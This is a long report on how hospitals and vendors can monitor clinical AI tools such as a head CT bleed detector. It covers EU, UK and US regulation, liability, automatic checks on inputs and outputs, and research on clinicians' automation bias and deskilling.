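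The usual remedy is to give each model a team. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that assign each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The toolkit in AMA's *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What’s next?* recommends a clinical champion, a data scientist or statistician, and an administrative leader. It is useful that these people know different things, but they can miss a fault if each sees only part of the evidence. After a scanner update at the example hospital, the IT professional knows about the update, the data scientist sees flags fall from 135 to 125, and the clinical lead has heard about two missed bleeds. None of them has enough evidence to raise an alarm, and each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. The team should therefore pool what it knows at the monthly review, and one person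 should sign the decision.

### The law in the European Union

Two EU regulations apply to a tool like this. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) deals mainly with the manufacturer. The AI Act adds duties for the hospital, which it calls the *deployer*. The manufacturer is usually the *provider*. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI medical device automatically counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it needs independent assessment before sale. That includes devices in Class IIa and above.

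Three articles of the Act divide the work of oversight:

- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and interrupt it.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to a written plan.

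Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think normal use poses a risk to health. A hospital where nobody can suspend the tool promptly would struggle to comply. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues in *The EU AI Act* (2026). They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

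Much of the evidence that the manufacturer needs under Article 72 is in the hospital's records. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* divides monitoring into technical, clinical and organisational parts. The manufacturer can measure much of the technical part, such as processing delays and changes in outputs, but it cannot easily see late diagnoses, overrides or gaps in staff training. The paper recommends that the manufacturer and the hospital explicitly allocate these tasks when the hospital buys the system.

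Shojaei and colleagues compared the MDR and the AI Act by applying them to a system that sorts prostate MRI scans. They found that the regulations overlap on planning and on investigating serious incidents. Only the MDR requires a rise in non-serious incidents to be reported, and almost all the rules on human oversight come from the AI Act. A manufacturer can align the monitoring required by the AI Act with its existing MDR monitoring system. The researchers found little guidance on how human oversight should work in practice or on what should happen when a system changes.

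Their prostate example shows why that guidance matters. When the system rules out significant cancer on a scan with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. An override button doesn't help if nobody opens the scan. To oversee those results, a hospital would have to select some scans for a radiologist to read. The study was a legal analysis and did not test how many would be enough.

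Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk duties, but the Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties, including the hospital's, would not apply directly. Hospitals should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, because compliance guides can be out of date. The MDR applies in the meantime.

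### The law in Britain

British law places most of the formal duty to monitor on manufacturers. The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 came into force on June 16, 2025. They require a manufacturer to run a surveillance system for its devices under a written plan, look for trends and report serious incidents. They do not apply in Northern Ireland, which follows EU device law.

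Since October 1, 2024, amended radiation safety regulations have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as CT scans. The inventory must record the company, the brand name, the current version, and the years the hospital first installed the software and installed the current version. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests listing other AI devices too, such as those that read MRI or ultrasound scans.

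The inventory lists the tools but does not show whether they work. A hospital could record the correct version of the head CT tool every year without ever counting the bleeds it missed. To monitor performance, the hospital has to rely on the college's guidance and the NHS standard DCB0160. More general law in England also requires care providers to ensure that their equipment is safe and that staff use it safely, and a hospital that ignored evidence of a dangerous fault could face a negligence claim.

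### The law in the United States

In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the head CT tool is a device. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

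A hospital may use two AI tools that look similar but are subject to very different legal oversight. The Minnesota Medical Association's *AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) points out that some AI with clinical uses falls outside the FDA's oversight and that no national policy governs it. The hospital's own monitoring may be the only routine check on such a tool.

For AI devices, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to the model and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, which lets it correct problems quickly. But the head CT tool could legally change without the hospital realising, so the purchase contract should require notice of every update. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance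 after sale. The FDA requires hospitals to report certain deaths and injuries, but does not generally require them to check the accuracy of the devices they use. In November 2026, it was considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*).

Accreditation partly fills the gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. According to Duke-Margolis (2026), the guidance treats unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as patient safety events. Under that definition, a rise in missed bleeds belongs in the hospital's safety system even if every patient recovers. The commission has also introduced a certification that assesses whether an organisation can monitor and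 validate its AI, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*. Both are voluntary, so the hospitals with the weakest monitoring can opt out.

### Should hospitals or vendors do the monitoring?

A vendor can see patterns that a single hospital cannot. Suppose the head CT tool misses half the bleeds in patients who have recently had brain surgery. The example hospital has two such bleeds a month, so it sees about one miss, which could easily be bad luck. A vendor with 50 similar customers could find about 50 misses among 100 bleeds in the same month. The vendor also knows how the model works, can repair it and earns money from it.

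Many hospitals also lack the staff to monitor AI well. One legal expert told Owens and colleagues that developers watch how a model performs at a large academic centre but don't know how it performs at a community clinic in southern Idaho, where it could fail without anyone noticing. If the law left monitoring entirely to hospitals, patients at the smallest ones would probably have the least protection.

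But the vendor usually lacks the final diagnosis, so it learns about a missed bleed only if the hospital sends the radiologist's report. It may not know that the hospital has upgraded a scanner, and it cannot see when an emergency doctor treats an unflagged scan as clear. It also has a commercial reason to blame poor results on the customer's equipment.

The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, describes a middle course in which models are periodically retested on existing test data and registries combine results from many health systems to reveal harmful trends. The registries could solve the problem of small numbers, provided that hospitals sent in diagnoses as well as the tool's outputs. Retesting on old images would do less, because it would show whether an update had damaged the software but not how the tool handles scans from a new machine.

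The most workable arrangement divides responsibility according to the evidence each party can collect. The hospital counts misses, checks how staff use the tool and suspends it when necessary, while the vendor combines results from its customers, looks for rare failures and repairs the model. Each needs information from the other, so the contract should require the hospital to send its confirmed misses and the vendor to share performance reports, announce updates and warn every customer about a fault found at one of them. Small hospitals would still need outside help counting misses, perhaps from a regional network.

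### Who pays when a patient is harmed

On October 29, 2026, the American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, published an issue brief that gives physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The association argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much about the tools is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses may require a hospital or practice to cover the vendor's legal costs even when the fault is in the software.

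In November the association adopted a policy that goes further. Bettelheim and Owens report that it calls for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required use of a particular product.

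The argument is persuasive when a physician could not have found the error. The association's example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to check. Liability would then punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, while the vendor that could have improved the software paid nothing. But the association is lobbying for its own members, and broad protection from liability could give physicians less reason to check what they can.

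Much would depend on the words "as intended". A radiologist who read a scan carelessly because the head CT tool had not flagged it would be going beyond the tool's intended use and should not be shielded. If the hospital had doubled the number of scans per shift because it had bought the tool, the case for holding the hospital responsible would be much stronger. How much the law can fairly expect of clinicians also depends on whether they can reliably catch AI errors even with enough time.

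Contracts can already shift legal liability away from AI developers. Bettelheim and Owens describe a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told them that US courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects the parties in such cases to blame one another and to rely on contracts that reallocate liability. Patients may also struggle to get information about how a product works. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who co-wrote a report on the subject with Cohen and others, thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues.

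Liability can also discourage monitoring. Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals have a reason to remain ignorant, because they are not always liable for harms they claim not to have known about. A monthly count of missed bleeds could become evidence against a hospital that did nothing about them. The researchers' interviews make this motive plausible but do not show how often it affects decisions. Lawmakers could weaken it by making hospitals legally responsible for failing to carry out reasonable checks.

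## Checking each input and output automatically

Software can run some checks without anyone having to remember them. In the short time between the end of a head CT and the arrival of a flag on the worklist, it can check whether the AI tool should read the scan, whether the images are complete and clear, whether they resemble those used to validate the tool, and whether the tool's answer is reliable enough to show.

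Suppose a 74-year-old woman has a scan at 3 a.m. after a fall, and she has a thin layer of blood between her skull and brain. If her scan fails a check, the worklist should mark it as not analysed and give the reason, so that nobody mistakes it for a scan the tool found normal. The radiologist should then read it without the tool. Every check also stops some good scans. If each of four checks wrongly stopped 2% of them, the example hospital would lose the tool's help on about 78 of its 1,000 scans a month.

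### Scope and image quality

The simplest check compares the image file with limits the hospital wrote down before deployment, such as limits on age, scan protocol and scanner software. It takes a few lines of code and needs no access to the AI model. Checking the software version could have caught the mammography upgrade that tripled an AI tool's recall rate.

But an algorithm can still make an error when the file is accurate. Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, tested a head CT algorithm on 1,000 consecutive scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. One of its nine false positives came from a patient who had received a contrast scan earlier that day. The later scan was non-contrast, so a protocol check would have passed it, but contrast left in the blood vessels apparently misled the algorithm.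 To catch this, the software would have to look up the patient's other recent scans.

Quality checks look for missing slices, blur and streaks. Missing slices are easy to find because the file records each slice's position, and the software can request them again from the scanner. Blur is harder to judge. Four of the nine false positives had image artefacts, and in three of those four the patient had moved. A strict limit on blur would prevent some of these errors, but it would also reject scans from confused patients who cannot lie still, and they may be among those who most need a quick reading.

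### Scans unlike the training data

A scan can meet every written limit and still be unlike anything the tool was trained on. *Out-of-distribution detection* is the attempt to recognise such inputs. Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation* that the obvious approach, checking the tool's own uncertainty, can fail badly.

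One study trained networks to outline bleeds on head CTs and measured confidence in three standard ways: from the output probabilities, from disagreement among five networks, and from disagreement among repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. It then tested the networks on prostate MRIs, colon CTs and other images that were not head CTs. The networks falsely marked bleeds in these images too, with confidence scores that overlapped those for real bleeds. On head scans with rescaled brightness, false bleeds often received higher confidence than real ones.

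Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories, so a network trained to tell cars from trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. In one test, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect photographs of dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features for them were from those for the training images. This worked barely better than guessing. Larger models and ensembles did not solve the problem. A check can also wrongly flag an ordinary scan as unfamiliar because a faint bleed makes the classifier unsure. Hospitals therefore need separate checks for unfamiliar scans and for difficult ones.

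Graham and colleagues built a separate filter that does not look for bleeds at all. One network compresses each scan into 1,573 codes. A second, trained on 687 head CTs, estimates how probable each code is given the codes before it:

probability of the scan = p(code 1) × p(code 2, given code 1) × p(code 3, given codes 1 and 2) × …

The filter blocks any scan to which it assigns a very low probability. The researchers measured it by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random faulty scan as less probable than a random normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). The AUC was 1.00 for every type of image that was not a head CT and for brightness errors, and at least 0.96 for missing sections. It was only 0.55 for scans flipped left to right and 0.49 for mild noise. The networks still performed fairly well on flipped and noisy scans, so these failures matter less for finding a bleed. But a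 flipped scan could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the head, so the hospital would need another safeguard.

The filter doesn't need access to the detector's internals, but it does need images like those used to train the detector, which often only the vendor has. It is also not guaranteed to work. Li and colleagues point to limitations in this kind of model too, and earlier models of this kind sometimes rated unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Graham and colleagues did not see this, though they had only 47 normal scans for comparison.

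*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) questions whether medical imaging needs such complex filters, since standardised equipment produces less varied images than everyday photography. It is plausible that simpler filters could reject a scan of the wrong body part, but less plausible that they could detect a subtle change in image processing.

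### What a confidence score can promise

Suppose that the woman's scan passes all these checks and the tool puts the probability of a bleed at 8%. Software can judge the reliability of that answer in several ways:

| Method | What it offers | Condition | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Of all scans scored 8%, about 8% show a bleed | New scans resemble those used for calibration | Probability scores; scans with known diagnoses |
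| Conformal prediction | A set of answers that includes the truth at least, say, 90% of the time | New scans are exchangeable with the calibration scans | Probability scores; scans with known diagnoses |
| Deferral with an accuracy guarantee | A chosen accuracy, with high probability, among the scans the tool answers | New scans are exchangeable with the calibration scans | Probability scores; scans with known diagnoses |
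| Agreement with other models | A warning when they disagree, with no guarantee | The other models make different mistakes | Only the tool's final answer, once someone has trained the other models |

*Exchangeable* means that a new scan could just as well have been one of the calibration scans. None of these methods requires access to the model's internals, unlike the random switching-off that Graham and colleagues tested. The first three do require probability scores, which some commercial products do not provide.

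Conformal prediction has the most impressive-sounding guarantee. To use it, the hospital takes, say, 500 past scans with confirmed diagnoses and notes the probability that the tool gave to the correct answer on each. Suppose that this probability was at least 15% on 90% of the scans. For each new scan, the software then lists every answer to which the tool gives at least 15%. A scan with a 40% probability of a bleed gets both answers, "bleed" and "no bleed". The woman's scan gets only "no bleed". Apart from a small correction for sample size, this procedure guarantees that

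P(the list includes the true answer) ≥ 90%

The woman's list is wrong, but this doesn't violate the guarantee. At the example hospital, where 10% of scans show a bleed, a list that always contained only "no bleed" would be right 90% of the time and miss every bleed. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) found a milder version of this problem in images of skin lesions. The overall guarantee held, but the lists included the truth too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles. Calibrating each condition separately would help, but there may be too few cases of rare conditions to do this. The method is also of little use when only two answers are possible, since a list with both tells a clinician almost nothing.

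The guarantee can fail when the patient population changes. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease models, lists meant to include the correct answer 90% of the time did so only 22–25% of the time in a different hospital population. Two models still listed only one answer for almost every patient, and it was wrong for about three quarters of them. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, found that coverage near the 90% target in validation could later range from 12% to 100%.

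The kidney study recommends treating such a fall as an alarm. That could help someone who reviews many cases, but nobody can count how often the lists were right until the diagnoses are known, which is too late for the woman at 3 a.m. Recalibration can restore the guarantee, as Mehrtens and colleagues showed using 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics.

### Leaving uncertain scans to a person

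A tool can decline to answer instead of listing possible answers. Yoon and colleagues tested an algorithm that gave each slice of a scan a probability. They counted a scan as positive if at least three slices reached 90%, and as negative if no more than one reached 60%. The remaining scans got no prediction.

The algorithm called 103 of the 1,000 scans positive and 729 negative, and made no prediction for the other 168. The positive predictive value for bleeds and other urgent findings was 91%, and the negative predictive value was 94%, but the algorithm flagged only 83 of the 165 scans with acute bleeding. It passed 41 of the rest to a person without a prediction and called the other 41 negative. Most of the missed bleeds were small, like the 74-year-old's, and Yoon and colleagues concluded that trained readers should still review negative scans promptly.

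Hand-set thresholds can also perform worse on new data. In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues found that the same rule had a positive predictive value of 92% on one set of scans and 70% on another from the same hospital. Their method tests a range of thresholds on scans with known diagnoses, calculates a cautious upper limit for the error rate at each, and keeps the thresholds that meet the hospital's targets. With targets of 90% for positive predictive value and 95% for negative predictive value, it deferred 14% of scans and produced 8 false positives, compared with 233 for a single threshold with the same negative predictive value.

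However, the guarantee for negative results failed on a set of 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled with particular care. The calibration labels came from routine radiology reports, which had probably missed some abnormalities, so the threshold was too lenient. If a hospital calibrates a tool on its own reports, any abnormalities its radiologists missed will weaken the guarantee in the same way.

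The largest test of deferral in practice, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 460,000 women screened for breast cancer at 12 sites in Germany. The AI system marked 57% of examinations as normal and left most of the rest to the radiologists. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the system showed an alert. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

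The radiologists chose when to use the AI system, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment. They also still read the examinations marked as normal, and found 20 cancers among them. The study is therefore better evidence for using AI to support readers than for letting it decide alone. Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past Dutch mammograms to test a system in which the AI decided alone when it was confident and two radiologists read the rest, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. One of the researchers told RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, that screening was "not there yet".

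### Five models that check a sixth

Hospitals cannot apply these methods to a product that returns only "bleed" or "no bleed". Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, designed the Ensembled Monitoring Model for such products. At Stanford, they trained five neural networks of different designs to detect bleeds, using 18,370 CT studies from a public dataset. Each network analyzes the same scan as the commercial detector and gives its own yes-or-no answer. The number of networks that agree with the detector indicates how far to trust its answer.

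The researchers tried this with an FDA-cleared detector on 2,919 CT studies, of which 1,315 showed a bleed:

| | All five agreed with the detector | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 1,479 (51%) | 848 (29%) |
| Detector wrong | 138 (about 4%) | 454 (16%) |

The detector was wrong on 9% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it and on 35% of those where at least one disagreed. The networks tended to agree on large bleeds and clearly normal brains, and to disagree on faint bleeds and on calcifications or tumours that look like blood.

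With advice from radiologists, Fang and colleagues turned the number of agreeing networks into a signal for the reader:

| Detector's answer | More confidence | No change | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

"Less confidence" is a warning to read the scan in the usual way, without relying on the detector. A warning is a false alarm if the detector was right. The researchers resampled their scans to simulate three levels of prevalence. The last column below is calculated from their published counts and percentages.

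| Detector's answer | Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms, as a share of all scans | Errors caught per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 |

As bleeds became rarer, warnings about positive answers became more valuable because more of the detector's flags were false, but warnings about negative answers became less valuable. About 15% of the detector's "no bleed" answers were wrong at 30% prevalence, compared with 7% at 15% prevalence and 2% at 5%. The warnings caught roughly a fifth of the missed bleeds at every prevalence, so they caught fewer as bleeds became rarer, while the number of correct answers that might trigger a false alarm grew. Per 1,000 scans, the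 warnings would catch 23 missed bleeds and raise 11 false alarms at 30% prevalence, compared with 11 bleeds and 13 false alarms at 15%, and 4 bleeds and 14 false alarms at 5%.

Fang and colleagues concluded that warnings about negative answers brought a net benefit only at 30%. They compared the percentage gain in accuracy directly with the percentage of false alarms, although a missed bleed can kill and a second look may take a few minutes. A department might consider 14 extra looks worthwhile to find four bleeds, but its radiologists might also begin to ignore the warnings.

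The trade-off could differ between departments of the same hospital. At Stanford, 35% of inpatient head CTs showed a bleed, compared with 9% of outpatient scans and 7% of emergency scans. A threshold that worked well on the wards could therefore burden the emergency department with false alarms. If another hospital's emergency department saw many severe injuries, a threshold that was useful there could do more harm than good in the outpatient clinic. Each department needs to measure its own prevalence before anyone sets the threshold. The trade-off also depends on the quality of the detector. This one missed 40% of the bleeds in the test, and a better one would leave fewer errors for the monitor to find.

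The 138 errors that all five networks shared are a more serious problem. They are a small share of all the scans but 23% of the detector's errors, and 117 of them were missed bleeds. If each network had a 50% chance of catching a bleed the detector missed, and their errors were independent, all five would miss about 3% of these bleeds. The actual figure was 22%. The networks were trained on the same dataset, and faint bleeds are hard for all of them to detect. The researchers do not know whether the commercial detector was also trained on that dataset.

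If the woman's thin bleed is one of these, the radiologist sees "no bleed" with a signal to be more confident, which is worse than no signal. Fang and colleagues suggest training the monitors on artificial examples of difficult scans, but have not tested this. A hospital could also leave out the reassurance and show only the warnings, but it would lose some of the time the system might save.

Agreement does not replace the earlier checks either. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, note that flawed data, poor image quality and improper display can also undermine a tool. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring before a tool can be deployed, which would help hospitals that lack the labelled scans and computing power to train five networks of their own. The gains in accuracy are also still hypothetical,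 because the 2025 study used stored scans and assumed that radiologists would correct every error they were warned about.

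## Relying on clinicians to catch AI errors

Most automatic checks depend on a person to follow up. A warning about the 74-year-old woman's scan helps her only if the radiologist looks again and finds the thin bleed. If no warning appears, the radiologist is the last check on the tool's "no bleed" result.

### The check as signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how people tell a faint signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to the oversight of AI. The signal is a wrong output, and each check has one of four results:

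| | Output is wrong | Output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician rejects it | Hit | False alarm |
| Clinician accepts it | Miss | Correct acceptance |

Two numbers summarise a clinician's performance. *Discrimination* (d′) measures how well they tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The *criterion* (c) measures how much evidence of an error they need before rejecting an output.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

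c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The example head CT tool gives 55 wrong outputs per 1,000 scans (45 false flags and 10 missed bleeds). Three radiologists with the same d′ of about 2.5 but different criteria would do this:

| Criterion | Wrong outputs caught, of 55 | Correct outputs rejected, of 945 | Total mistakes |
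|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (c = 0) | 49 | 101 | 107 |
| Middle (c = 0.4) | 44 | 47 | 58 |
| Strict (c = 1.1) | 31 | 9 | 33 |

The strict radiologist makes the fewest mistakes but lets 24 wrong outputs through, four times as many as the lenient one. In theory, the best policy is to reject an output when the evidence against it, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

(share of outputs correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

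If both mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 945 ÷ 55, or about 17, close to the strict radiologist's. If a miss is 17 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 and the lenient radiologist is right.

The consequences for clinicians themselves also affect how readily they reject an AI output, and may lead them to accept one they think is wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who believes that a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, although an AI tool has flagged it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means extra documentation, a longer conversation with the patient, and possible liability if the tool is right.

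### Rare errors, time pressure and a reliable tool

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task in which 40–60% of trials contained a target with one in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one. Their criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets hardly changed. Miss rates in some experiments rose from 10% to more than 30%. Professionals such as radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable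 data.

A triage tool makes bleeds rarer among the scans it leaves unflagged. At the example hospital, 10% of all head CTs show a bleed, but only 10 of the 865 unflagged scans (1.2%) do. A radiologist reading the unflagged scans is therefore looking for something much rarer than before the hospital bought the tool. Most of the experiments did not involve AI, but they are relevant to catching AI errors because any bleed on an unflagged scan is one the tool missed.

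Feedback after every case can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments with this feedback, probably because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. If radiologists were told after each scan that the AI tool had been right again, they might well look less carefully at the next one. A brief from AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality, also warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if a model rarely errs.

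The same brief describes automation bias as a particular problem under time pressure or heavy workload. That is plausible, but the experimental support is mixed. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of time limits, although the timed experiments may have used easier images. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw AI advice. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate but made the resulting errors larger, although the study had too little usable data to test this formally. Experiments that require an answer on every image also can't show how often busy clinicians skip checking the AI's output.

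### What clinicians do with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but no real system was used. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. The 30% error rate in the last 40 mammograms was higher than most hospitals would accept from a real product.

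More recent trials have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

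In one trial, physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

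In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each, and recorded their answers before and after they saw an AI's. The AI was CORA, a system that retrieves and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025. The physicians judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answers.

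Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 correct ones. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician resisted the bad advice 65% of the time. This depended heavily on the citations:

| | Resisted wrong advice | Resisted correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support it | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28 of 121 (23%) |
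| No citation seemed to support it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

These counts imply that c rose from about −0.9 to 0.6 when a citation seemed to fit, meaning physicians became much readier to accept CORA's answer whether it was right or wrong. Their d′ also fell, from about 1.0 to 0.3, but the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion about that drop. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been more convincing even without them.

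Explaining AI recommendations to clinicians has not solved the problem of missed errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations were provided.

Routine correspondence poses a similar risk. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians answered patient messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited. In pilots at real clinics, however, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. This is only partly reassuring, because a doctor who shortens a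 draft or softens its tone may not have checked the dose in it.

Harm looks much rarer when the AI is usually right and nobody has planted errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised crossover trial in which the model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all observations, the figure the paper reports, but 10% of the 120 in which this harm could have occurred. A hospital can use the first figure to estimate how many patients might be harmed, but the second is a better guide to how well pathologists resist a wrong answer.

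### Whether clinicians lose their skills

To recognise a wrong AI output, a clinician must be able to do the work unaided. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs of skill loss at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, they worked with it on some days and without it on others.

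The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

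The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with or without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired endoscopists might have found fewer adenomas even if their skills were intact.

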